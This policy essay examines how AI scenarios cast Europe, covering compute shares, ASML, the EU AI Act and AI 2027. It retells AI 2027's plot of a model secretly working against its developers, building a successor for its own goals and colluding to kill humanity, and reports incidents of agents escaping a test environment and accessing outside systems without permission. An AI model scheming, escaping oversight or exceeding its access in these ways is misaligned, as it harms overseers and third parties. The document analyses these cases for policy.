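# Europe's role in AI future scenarios as regulator, bystander or contender

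## Scenarios, computing power and the five roles given to Europe

Over the past few years, researchers and think tanks have published a small number of detailed scenarios for how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might develop. Most focus on the United States and China, and Europe usually appears as a regulator or as a bystander affected by decisions made elsewhere. Some European writers have responded with proposals in which Europe builds leading models itself, bargains for access to other countries' models, or mediates between the two powers. All of these works concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and many also concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and they think it could plausibly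 arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

### Scenario, forecast, plan and warning

A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, written to test or prompt decisions. Its writers need not think that future the most likely one. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, calls the stories in its 2025 scenario set "not predictive". Its team chose nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents will be able to speed up AI research at least threefold, which allow 512 combinations of answers. The team discarded the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and sorted the rest into about ten groups. It left out a world with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, although it did not think such a world unlikely, because futures with misuse matter more to policymakers. The share of scenarios in a set that end badly therefore shouldn't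 be read as the probability of a bad outcome.

A forecast is a claim that something will happen, usually with a number and a date. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the numerical companion to a story that appeared in June 2026, puts the world's AI data centres at around 370 gigawatts by 2031, up from about 30 at the start of 2026, and readers will be able to check that figure in 2031. A plan sets out recommended steps towards a goal. For example, Negele and colleagues want the President of the European Commission to commission an "AGI Preparedness Report" and receive it within about six months. A warning describes a future so that readers will prevent it, so if the warning succeeds, that future does not happen.

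Many texts are several of these at once. Europe 2031 (2026) is a novella with two fictional main characters, and by its last chapter, set in March 2031, Europe has "all but lost the ability to chart its own path". Its writers, a small group of AI researchers, think-tankers and investors, say that the storyline is not a prediction and that they want to shake the continent into action. An epilogue set in 2034 looks back at the choices still open in June 2026 and is close to a plan.

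The mixture makes such a text hard to criticise. Days after it appeared, the US government pushed the American developer Anthropic to block foreigners' access to its most capable models for a time. AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026) pointed out that such restrictions begin only in 2029 in the story. As a forecast, the story was off by three years, but the event comes close to vindicating it as a warning. It seems fairest to judge the numbers in these texts as forecasts and the plot more loosely, by whether each step could follow from the one before.

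### Five roles and three questions

Europe plays one or more of five roles in these texts. As a regulator, it shapes AI through rules for its own market and may hope they spread abroad (the "Brussels effect"). As a bystander, it bears the consequences of AI without influencing its course. As a contender, it builds frontier models itself or leads a joint project to build them. As an ally, it gains access or influence by bargaining within a group of states, often with other middle powers (countries with real economic or technical weight that are not superpowers). As a broker, it mediates between the United States and China or verifies their agreements.

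Europe can be both a regulator and a bystander, if its rules don't bind anyone who matters to the outcome. But roles also compete for money and political attention, and the sharpest disagreement in the European literature is over whether Europe should be a contender or an ally. According to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, the Europe 2031 group would rather see Europe build leverage than bet on moonshot projects that might fail. Leverage here means the ability to win concessions by controlling something others need. RAND, an American research institute, similarly advised a unit of the European Commission that the EU should stop betting on self-sufficiency in every layer of the technology and build AI-critical infrastructure that lets it negotiate continued access to chips and frontier models.

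Supplying the AI boom does not give Europe a sixth role, because a country that profits from the boom but has no say in its direction is still a bystander. In *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, Soumaya Keynes counts just one European model among the top 64 large language models, but denies that the EU is a passive spectator, because the boom is showing up in European economic data. That is good news for the economy, but it does not change Europe's role.

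We sort these cases by asking of each text whether Europe acts, what instrument it uses (a law, a budget, a refusal to export), and whether that changes the outcome.

The last question is the hardest to answer, because it needs a comparison between the same world with and without the European move. A single storyline, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* from 2021, can show closely how one event leads to the next, but it offers nothing to compare with. A set of branching stories allows the comparison if Europe's behaviour varies between them, but often it doesn't. Of the nine questions behind the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, two concern the race between the United States and China, and the EU comes up once, as a signatory to a safety agreement.

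### Which Europe?

No single government runs Europe. The European Union makes common market law for its 27 member states, while national governments keep most of the tax revenue, the armies and the power to license sensitive exports. The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020 and makes its own AI policy, and Norway never joined. Scenario writers switch between these meanings of "Europe", sometimes within a paragraph, so a scenario can easily have "Europe" make a threat that no European authority has the power to carry out.

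Estimates of Europe's AI capacity also depend on which countries are counted. The Europe 2031 group includes the United Kingdom and Norway, but an EU official would count neither. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, expect the United Kingdom to have the world's third-largest AI data centre capacity by 2030, at nearly 3 per cent of the total. Most European AI capacity is now in the Nordic countries, led by Norway. On current plans, France will overtake them by 2031, with more than a third of the continent's total.

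### Compute, inference and open weights

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. During training, computers adjust a model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it performs well on a huge body of data. The Centre for Future Generations cites estimates that the compute used for training has grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010. Running the finished model for users, called inference, used to be cheap by comparison. But newer models give better answers when they compute for longer before replying, so more inference chips now allow better answers as well as more of them. Europe therefore needs a supply of chips to run foreign models as well as permission to use them. If AI does a large share of a country's office work, every hour of that work will require chips.

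Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so no company or government can switch it off from abroad, though the user still needs chips. Once the weights are released, however, the developer can no longer stop misuse. The Centre also doubts that open-weight developers would stay near the frontier if progress were fast, because closed laboratories would pull ahead and governments would want to contain dangerous capabilities. A strategy that relies on free models therefore depends on slower progress, or on others choosing to give advanced models away.

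Analysts measure compute in gigawatts of electric power or in H100-equivalents. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. *Methodology*, by the AI hardware research group Epoch AI, puts the cost of a gigawatt of computing equipment in an AI data centre at $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines H100-equivalents as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a given stock of hardware in operations per second. The choice of measure matters most for China, whose chips need more power for the same work. Europe 2031 puts China's share of world compute at about 11 per cent in gigawatts and around 5 per cent in H100-equivalents. The ratio between Europe and the United States hardly changes because they use the same hardware.

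### ASML and the machines behind the chips

Production of the leading AI chips depends on one European company, ASML in the Netherlands. American firms such as Nvidia design most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. To print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) report in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that China's inability to make or import such equipment has severely hampered its efforts to produce AI chips at home.

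EUV machines also limit how much compute the whole industry can add. The Europe 2031 group expects yearly growth in world compute to slow from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of EUV constraints. It assumes about 700 machines by then. If half their capacity went into AI chips, they could yield 390 to 430 gigawatts of compute between 2026 and 2031, only slightly more than the group forecasts.

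People looking for European leverage therefore end up at ASML, though it is less clear how much leverage the firm gives Europe. Chips already in data centres would keep running if the Dutch refused to sell, so a refusal would take effect slowly. It would also hurt the Dutch economy, where machinery output in September 2026 was 43 per cent higher than a year earlier, largely because of ASML. The United States already influences the firm's sales, and the Centre for Future Generations lists ASML among the companies that reported substantial losses after Washington tightened export controls on China. The Dutch government issues the export licence, so any threat made in Brussels would depend on its support.

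### Five per cent against eighty

European texts tend to start by comparing Europe's share of the world's AI compute, about 5 per cent, with the United States' 80 per cent. Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI-driven irrelevance* reported these figures from the Europe 2031 group. The texts use shares because the total is growing so fast. AI World calculates that American capacity is on course to grow fifteenfold by 2031, so European capacity would also have to grow fifteenfold to keep the relative gap the same. RAND therefore advises the EU to set its targets as a percentage of world capacity.

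The 5 per cent figure is reasonably accurate, but the 80 per cent looks high. Such figures usually come from the dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues assembled. In March 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance in that dataset and China had 15 per cent. The EU had a seventeenth of the American amount, or between 4 and 5 per cent of the total. The sample covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, but Pilz and colleagues cross-checked the national shares against other data and consider them robust.

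Later texts mostly repeat the result rather than test it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) gives 75 per cent for the United States and less than 5 for the EU. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, gave the same figures in a September 2026 article, which 冯 (2026) summarised for the Chinese outlet Yicai in *不足5%！欧洲AI算力全球占比悬殊，德拉吉呼吁欧洲大规模建设AI数据中心*. An Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, *Nvidia CEO Encourages Europe's Lagging AI Sector, Encourages Data Center Buildout* (2026), repeated 5 and 75 per cent in October. *The Compute Coalition* links to Epoch AI's country data, which come from the same dataset, and the other two pairs of figures are so close to it that they probably do as well, which would make all three citations of one count from early 2025.

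Phillips-Robins and colleagues also check absolute size, and find that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to contain less computing power than one Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that serves Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists that site at 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. Five per cent of the 30 gigawatts that the Europe 2031 group assumes for the whole world would be 1.5 gigawatts, so the two methods give figures of the same order of magnitude.

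The newest independent count, by Xie and colleagues, is from November 2026. They compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres from public records and identified the AI facilities by direct evidence or by features such as power density and liquid cooling. The United States held 67 per cent of the 13.8 gigawatts they identified for 2024, and would hold 73 per cent of 48.5 gigawatts in 2030 if documented plans go ahead. They give no total for Europe, but the United States, China and the United Kingdom account for 81 per cent of the 2030 figure, leaving 19 per cent for the entire EU, Japan, South Korea, India, Malaysia and all other countries. That is compatible with a European share of about 5 per cent but does not confirm it. Epoch AI's own database of sites cannot confirm it either, because as of 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46 per cent of world AI compute and most of its entries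 were American. A share between two thirds and three quarters is a safer estimate for the United States than 80 per cent.

All these national shares count chips by location, not by owner. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. That figure is similar to the American share by location, but a Microsoft data centre in Norway would count as European by location and American by ownership. The Europe 2031 group mixes the two measures. It writes of the compute a continent "owns", but takes its European figure from a list of sites in Europe and its Chinese figure from Epoch AI's ownership data. Neither measure shows who uses the chips, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of those they train and run their models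 on.

Counting compute by location makes sense for a regulator, because a state can inspect, tax or, in an emergency, requisition what is on its territory. A contender needs chips it can assign to its own training runs, and the baseline overstates how many of those Europe has. Draghi wrote that most of the data centres now under construction in Europe serve American technology giants, and even newer cloud firms operating there, such as Nscale, sell most of their capacity to American buyers. None of the datasets includes the share of compute that Europeans own or control, but it is probably well below 5 per cent.

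## The AI Act and Europe as exporter of rules

The case for Europe as a regulator rests largely on the Brussels effect, a theory that the legal scholar Anu Bradford set out in 2012. She argued that EU rules spread abroad mainly through markets, because a company that wants European customers must follow European rules and often finds it cheapest to follow them everywhere. In 2024 the Council of the EU, where EU governments meet, said that the AI Act "can set a global standard", a hope that *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* traces back to Bradford.

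### How EU rules spread

EU rules spread abroad when companies sell EU-compliant products in countries that don't require compliance (the de facto effect) and when governments write similar rules into their own law (the de jure effect). The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has had both effects since 2018. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a count in which 58 per cent of popular websites gave Americans the GDPR's rights to delete their data and take it elsewhere. Six countries, including Japan and Argentina, had adopted similar laws.

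Bradford gives five conditions for the effect on companies:

1. Market size: the EU has so many paying customers that leaving would hurt.
2. Regulatory capacity: the EU has officials who can write workable rules and punish companies that break them.
3. Strict standards: EU rules are tougher than other countries' on at least some points, since otherwise there is nothing to export.
4. Inelastic targets: the rules attach to something that can't easily move. A bank can shift money from Frankfurt to Singapore to escape a rule, but a shopper in Frankfurt stays there, and sellers can reach her only under EU law.
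5. Non-divisibility: one version for the whole world costs less than a European version plus another for everyone else.

Siegmann and Anderljung turn these conditions into two decisions that a company makes when the EU passes a stricter law. The company first decides whether to stay in the European market. If it stays, it then decides whether to build a separate product for Europe or sell the European version everywhere, and the rule spreads only if it sells the European version everywhere.

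The second decision depends on which option is more profitable. Selling the European version abroad may put off some customers and adds a compliance cost to each sale, while keeping two versions means paying for two production processes. The cost of a second version depends largely on how early the versions have to diverge. It is very expensive if a rule affects how a developer trains its model, but costs almost nothing if the rule requires a disclaimer at the start of a chat, which the developer can switch off outside Europe.

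Governments may also copy the EU's rules because they think the rules are good, encounter them in international standards bodies, or want smoother trade with Europe. Companies that already comply may lobby their own governments to impose the same costs on local rivals. In that case, the EU's influence on companies would lead to influence on governments, but Siegmann and Anderljung found only one EU regulation that had demonstrably spread this way, a scheme for environmental audits.

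They wrote while the AI Act was still a draft, and tentatively expected both effects for parts of it. They thought the most likely cases were some of the systems the draft called "high-risk", such as AI in medical devices and software for managing workers. They were less sure about foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, because the draft contained no special duties for them. They thought the rules might spread here too if lawmakers added such duties and if complying meant changing how the models were trained.

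### What the Act asks of frontier developers

The final Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, those that may pose "systemic risks", must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these risks, which include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

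It is hard to specify in law what a good test for loss of control looks like, so the Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to fill in the details. Signing is voluntary, and a company may show in another way that it complies with the Act. Two of the Code's chapters cover transparency and copyright. The third, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) names the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio among the chairs who drafted it. Under this chapter, a developer writes a framework that sets out which levels of risk it will accept and how it will measure them. It then tests each model against the framework and sends the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

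Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed all three chapters. Elon Musk's company signed only the one on safety and security, and Meta signed none, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Act still applies to Meta. The Commission has said that non-signatories can expect more questions and will have to give more detailed answers.

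The duties took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out the powers it now has. The Office can demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code. It can then tell the developer to fix the problem or, in the extreme case, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. If the developer offers a remedy, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the case. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would be more than €9 billion.

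The Office moved fairly quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. More than 30 companies received one, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. Every enforcement step publicly known by late November 2026 was a request of this kind, so nobody yet knows how a developer would respond to an order to withdraw a model.

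In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations without permission. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked for more. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Huxiu's commentary explains that the Act excludes models that a company uses for research and development before placing them on the market, and that the OpenAI models were still in internal testing. If that reading holds, a developer that keeps its most capable model in-house has very few obligations under the Act for that model.

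The EU has delayed other parts of the Act. In July 2026 it adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was published in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside products such as machinery from August 2027 to August 2028. Providers of generative systems already on sale got until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their systems' output. The law also added bans, in force since the same day, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

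The Omnibus left the AI Office's powers over frontier developers unchanged, and the EU is now enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. Those rules barely existed in the draft that Siegmann and Anderljung studied for their 2022 forecast. They most expected a Brussels effect from the high-risk rules, but these don't apply yet.

### Bradford's conditions at the frontier

Non-divisibility is the condition that frontier AI meets best. A developer trains a very expensive model once and sells access to it everywhere. Testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting against theft both apply to that one model, so it makes little sense to do either only for Europeans. Features added later are easier to vary by market. A developer can filter answers differently in each country or label AI-generated images only where the law requires it. It can also release a model in the United States first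 and in Europe some months later, or never.

The EU's market is large. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* calls Europe the world's largest importer of digital services and argues that the main drivers of the Brussels effect remain mostly intact. *An export-control order in June exposed the real problem* puts EU spending on American technology at €264 billion a year. The essay uses the figure to show how dependent Europe is, but American companies would also lose that revenue if they left. However, most of that money is spent on things other than frontier models. A developer deciding whether to stay would look at Europe's share of its own sales, which neither source gives.

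The Act's targets are only partly inelastic, because sellers can move more easily than buyers. Siegmann and Anderljung thought European consumers unlikely to take their AI use abroad, and the Act also reaches some foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. But the Centre for European Reform notes that technology companies increasingly withhold new services from Europeans and blame EU law. A company that does this can stay in Europe while escaping the rules for that product, and the rules then don't affect the version it sells elsewhere.

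The EU's rules for AI are stricter than most governments', but not so clearly stricter than the companies' own practices. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares the third draft of the Code with the safety measures that leading developers had already adopted voluntarily. Where the two overlap, developers can follow the Code without changing what they do, but the Code makes those measures harder to drop. That could matter a good deal if competition tempts a developer to cut its testing short.

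Regulatory capacity looks like the weakest of the five. The AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The Omnibus gave the Office more to do, including supervising many AI products whose maker also built the underlying model. The Commission has the advantage of enforcing these rules itself, whereas GDPR enforcement depends on 27 national authorities of very uneven quality.

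*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes a problem that more staff wouldn't solve. Developers still partly decide for themselves what counts as safe and when they have tested enough, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Two companies can therefore both comply with the Code while meaning different things by "acceptable risk". The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

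The Office also needs political backing. When the Code appeared, Prović (2025) argued in *From Code to Compliance* that its success would depend on both the capacity and the will to enforce it. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump said the EU would pay "a very big price". The fine shows that the Commission will still penalise a large American company. But a fine under the AI Act might provoke a similar response, at a time when Europeans depend on American models far more than they did when Brussels wrote the GDPR.

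Evidence that other governments are copying the rules is harder to interpret. Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that the US federal government would follow the EU but thought individual states might, especially California. California has since passed a frontier AI law, SB 53, and Illinois has one too. According to Huxiu's commentary, California counts the computing power used in retraining a model and Illinois explicitly names development as a trigger, so both laws cover more of the training process than the AI Act does. The state laws could be a Brussels effect, or legislators in the EU, California and Illinois may have responded independently to the same problem. Siegmann and Anderljung warned that the two are difficult to tell apart, and Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) says the likely extent of copying in AI is hotly debated.

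### Few stories in which the rules steer anyone

It is easy to imagine all this working. The AI Office asks a developer for its test results, finds them inadequate and orders its own evaluation, which reveals a dangerous capability. To keep the model on sale, the developer offers stronger safeguards, and the Commission makes the offer binding. Because the developer maintains only one model, users outside the EU get the safeguards too. Every step except the last uses a power that the Office has held since August 2026.

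Yet neither of two prominent scenarios has a plot in which the Brussels effect steers a frontier developer. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 story about a race between American and Chinese developers, European rules don't change what the developers do. *Europe 2031* includes fictional proceedings by the AI Office, but the story still ends badly for Europe. The safety agreement in the Centre for Future Generations' questions would give the EU influence through diplomacy rather than the market. Three works can't show that nobody has written a story with such a plot, but they suggest that it isn't standard in AI scenarios. The closest match is a prediction rather than a story. The commentary in AI Frontiers expected the Code to shift developers towards safer practices.

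Dislike of the rules doesn't explain the gap. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, called the Code "surprisingly thoughtful" in the title of a 2025 post, which also described it as the world's first frontier AI regulation. The Europe 2031 group strongly supports the Code and the expert-led process behind it. Both groups could admire the text and still doubt that it would bind anyone at the decisive moment. In *AI 2027*, the company uses its most important models internally before releasing them to the public, and the AI Act's reach is most doubtful during that internal use. The Europe 2031 group worries instead about what happens to Europe's bargaining power when chips run short.

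### What scarce chips do to a regulator's power

Daan Juijn, a co-author of Europe 2031, explained this worry to Science|Business. The AI Act relies on American providers not wanting to lose the European market. If compute becomes very scarce, as he expects within a couple of years, they will have "very little incentive" to keep serving Europeans, because American customers will buy everything they can produce.

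There is decent evidence that chips are already in short supply. *Build, don't block*, an essay on the compute market, reports that the price of renting an Nvidia H100 chip on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The H100 is two generations old, so one would normally expect its price to fall. Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from below 40 per cent to over 70 per cent between the end of 2025 and spring 2026. In an issue brief, ICLE, a law and economics centre, expects severe supply constraints through at least 2027 and notes that the largest buyers have already signed multi-year contracts for frontier capacity.

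An example with invented numbers shows how the argument works and where it fails. A developer sells units of AI work that cost $2 each to run. American customers have 60 urgent jobs for which they would pay $10 each and 60 routine jobs for which they would pay $6 each. European customers have 20 of each and would pay the same prices. The developer charges the full amount customers would pay for each job. How much would it spend on complying with EU rules before it preferred to leave Europe?

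| Jobs the chips can handle | Profit serving both markets | Profit serving only America | Most it would pay to keep Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | $960 | $720 | $240 |
| 100 | $720 | $640 | $80 |
| 60 | $480 | $480 | $0 |

With enough chips for all 160 jobs, the developer would lose every European sale by leaving Europe, so it would accept up to $240 in compliance costs to stay. With chips for only 100 jobs, it serves the 80 urgent ones and 20 routine American ones. If it then leaves Europe, it can replace the 20 urgent European jobs with routine American work at $6 instead of $10, losing $4 on each, or $80 in total. In the last row, which is Juijn's case, it has chips for only 60 jobs. Urgent American work fills all of that capacity, so Europe has no leverage over the developer.

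Juijn is right that scarcity weakens the regulator. But Europe's power disappears only if the least valuable American customer would pay as much as the most valuable European one. Until then, a developer that leaves Europe loses the difference between what the two would pay. This is the best reply to the objection, and it seems fairly strong at present because developers still give away a lot of AI use to people who pay nothing, many of them American. A company short of chips would presumably cut back on those users before it turned away a German bank.

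The cost of compliance matters as much as what a developer would lose by leaving Europe. Much of what the Code requires, such as testing and documentation, is a fixed cost for each model, and a careful developer would bear most of it anyway. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $44 billion in spring 2026, according to *Build, don't block*, and only an enormous testing programme would use up a significant share of that. If California and Illinois require similar work, leaving Europe saves even less. A developer would be more likely to leave if it had to change its product in ways that customers dislike.

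In the middle row, the developer's turnover is $920, so one maximum fine of 3 per cent would cost about $28. That is much less than the $80 it would lose by leaving, so the fine alone wouldn't drive it out. The fine might not produce compliance either, because a developer that cared only about money would rather pay it once than spend $50 on following the rule. The power to withdraw a model from the market is the more serious threat because it puts the whole $80 at stake, but scarcity erodes that power.

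Competition between developers also helps Europe a little. If one developer leaves, its European customers with urgent needs will look for another supplier and may offer more than before, which gives the others a reason to stay. Some of those customers would never come back, so a developer that expects the shortage to end in 2028 would have to weigh a year or two of slightly higher profits against losing them permanently.

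The reply is weaker where Europeans aren't competing with American customers for the chips. A developer might decide that its own research is worth more than any sale, especially if AI can do much of that research. It would then cut off everyone, Americans included, and no regulator could influence it by threatening its sales. The US government could also reserve chips or models for Americans regardless of what Europeans would pay. In Europe 2031 it rations Europe's access to compute, and Washington's pressure on Anthropic in June 2026 to block foreign users showed that it is willing to intervene. The AI Act works by threatening to shut companies out of the European market, which gives it little influence over a US government that is already restricting what they can sell there.

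Europe would then need something other than customers to bargain with. The shortage that makes European buyers less important also makes chips in Europe more valuable, and The Future Society, a think tank, suggests that a given European share of compute will probably bring more leverage in a tighter market. The Europe 2031 group gives an extreme example, observing that anyone would think twice about restricting access for a continent with half the world's compute. Europe has about a twentieth, and the group wants it to build far more, partly to support regulation, since Juijn expects Europe to struggle to enforce the Code without that leverage.

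## Europe in AI 2027 and AI 2040

*AI 2027* is probably the most widely read scenario about advanced AI, and Europe plays very little part in it. Its successor, *AI 2040*, describes how governments could avoid the kind of race that ends in disaster in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project, a small team around the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote both. Both works are about superintelligence, which the team defines as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

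### The plot of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its own models to speed up AI research. China pools its researchers and chips in a rival project under the company DeepCent, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2 model. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. The company's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against them, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the press. A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether OpenBrain can keep using the model.

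The story splits here into two endings, each following a 6–4 committee vote. In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. Agent-4 builds a successor to serve its own goals, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down. Researchers shut Agent-4 down and build safer models, the United States and China agree on a treaty in July 2028, and humanity survives under a world government that America plainly controls.

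The stated aim of *AI 2027* was predictive accuracy. In notes added to the web edition, the team stresses that 2027 was only their most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

### Five passages about Europe

AI 2027 mentions European states or institutions in five passages, one of which refers to Britain only by implication. Four come before the story splits into two endings, one is in the slowdown ending, and none are in the race ending. The count excludes Russia and general remarks about "allies" or "the rest of the world".

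| Date in the story | What Europe knows or asks for | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 2027 | Britain's AI Safety Institute has a deal to see models before deployment. OpenBrain counts only external deployment, so London knows nothing about the models it uses in-house. | None |
| May 2027 (footnote) | The EU is also "behind the curve", because OpenBrain has not deployed its best models there. | None |
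| August 2027 | Washington gives the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, useful information and limited access to some copies of Agent-3. | The offer is Washington's own, to build goodwill before a possible conflict |
| October 2027 | European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" and hold summits that demand a pause. India, Israel, Russia and China join in. | None |
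| February 2028 (slowdown ending) | Some European leaders call for an independent AI effort. | None, and Europe's capabilities "continue to be insufficient" |

Europe is a bystander in all five. It twice tries to change that, first by organising other states against the United States and then by proposing to build its own AI, but it never uses a law, a budget or an export licence to back up what it wants. It never acts as the regulator described in the previous section.

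In AI 2027, China knows much more about America's leading AI than Britain, America's closest ally, does. In January 2027, the people who understand what Agent-2 can do are about 200 OpenBrain employees, 50 US officials and several spies working for China. A footnote breaks the officials down by department and lists no foreign government. Britain gets limited access in August, a month before Agent-4 arrives. In October, the allies discover that Washington had been placating them with obsolete models.

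The October summits, Europe's largest effort in AI 2027, take up one sentence. The White House is close to panic at the time, but over the leaked memo, OpenBrain's growing power and job losses, not over the summits. The summits also happen before the story splits into two endings, so they can't explain why the committee votes for a slowdown in only one of them. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute that vote to public pressure and the members' own fear of the model.

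Humanity would survive if just two of the committee's ten votes changed, so a European government that persuaded two members would have done more than anyone else in the story. The plot doesn't rule this out, and a committee that responds to public pressure might also respond to pressure from allies. But nobody in Europe tries to reach the members, and Europeans would have had very little time to find out who they were, because the US government sets up the committee that same month.

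### Which assumptions keep Europe out

Compute shares only partly explain why China matters more than Europe in AI 2027. In August 2027 American companies have 70 per cent of the world's compute, including OpenBrain's 20 per cent, and China has 10 per cent. That leaves about 20 per cent for everyone else, twice China's share. China matters because its government devotes almost all of its chips to one project and steals a leading model to run on them. Europe does neither. Its failure to combine its chips seems realistic. If Europe had the 5 per cent it has today, it would have half as much compute as China, but the chips would belong to many companies, most of them American, and no European authority could requisition data centres in 27 countries.

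In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and the full Agent-3 in-house, partly because they are dangerous and partly because it thinks their best use is further AI research. Governments can't object to a model they don't know about, and the EU's AI Act may not apply to a model kept in-house.

However, secrecy can't explain why the EU does nothing in July 2027. That month OpenBrain releases a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, to the public, although outside evaluators have just found that a modified version could help amateurs design biological weapons. The AI Office could investigate the model if OpenBrain sold it in Europe, but AI 2027 doesn't say whether Europeans can buy it. Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario in April 2025, before the Code of Practice existed and more than a year before the Office could enforce anything, so the EU's inaction is probably just an omission. European governments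 might have learned from an investigation how far ahead OpenBrain was, three months before they read it in a newspaper, though the investigation wouldn't have stopped Agent-4.

The most important assumption is the speed of AI progress. OpenBrain's algorithms improve three times as fast as they would without AI help in January 2027, ten times as fast by June and about fifty times as fast by September, or about a year of progress every week. In the race ending, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans could have kept control. Diplomats therefore have less than three months after the leak to agree on a pause, persuade Washington and Beijing to accept it and work out how to check that both comply.

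The same assumption makes an independent European effort hopeless by February 2028. By then, OpenBrain's AI research runs at 200 times the normal pace and DeepCent's at 150 times. A European team without comparable models would need almost four years to do what OpenBrain does in a week.

Speed also largely explains why ASML doesn't appear in AI 2027, even though the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC does. China could blockade or invade Taiwan and cut off more than 80 per cent of the supply of American AI chips. But if the Netherlands stopped exporting ASML's lithography machines in October 2027, that wouldn't reduce the number of chips OpenBrain had in December.

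But Kokotajlo and colleagues are very unsure about the pace, and think the progress they assign to 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At the slowest pace, that year of progress would take five years, which would give a Dutch export ban time to reduce the supply of new chips and European governments time to pool theirs. Europe's irrelevance therefore depends on a pace that the team isn't confident about. In July 2025 the team also moved its median forecast back by a year and a half, but a later start only gives Europe more time to prepare, not more time to react once the acceleration begins.

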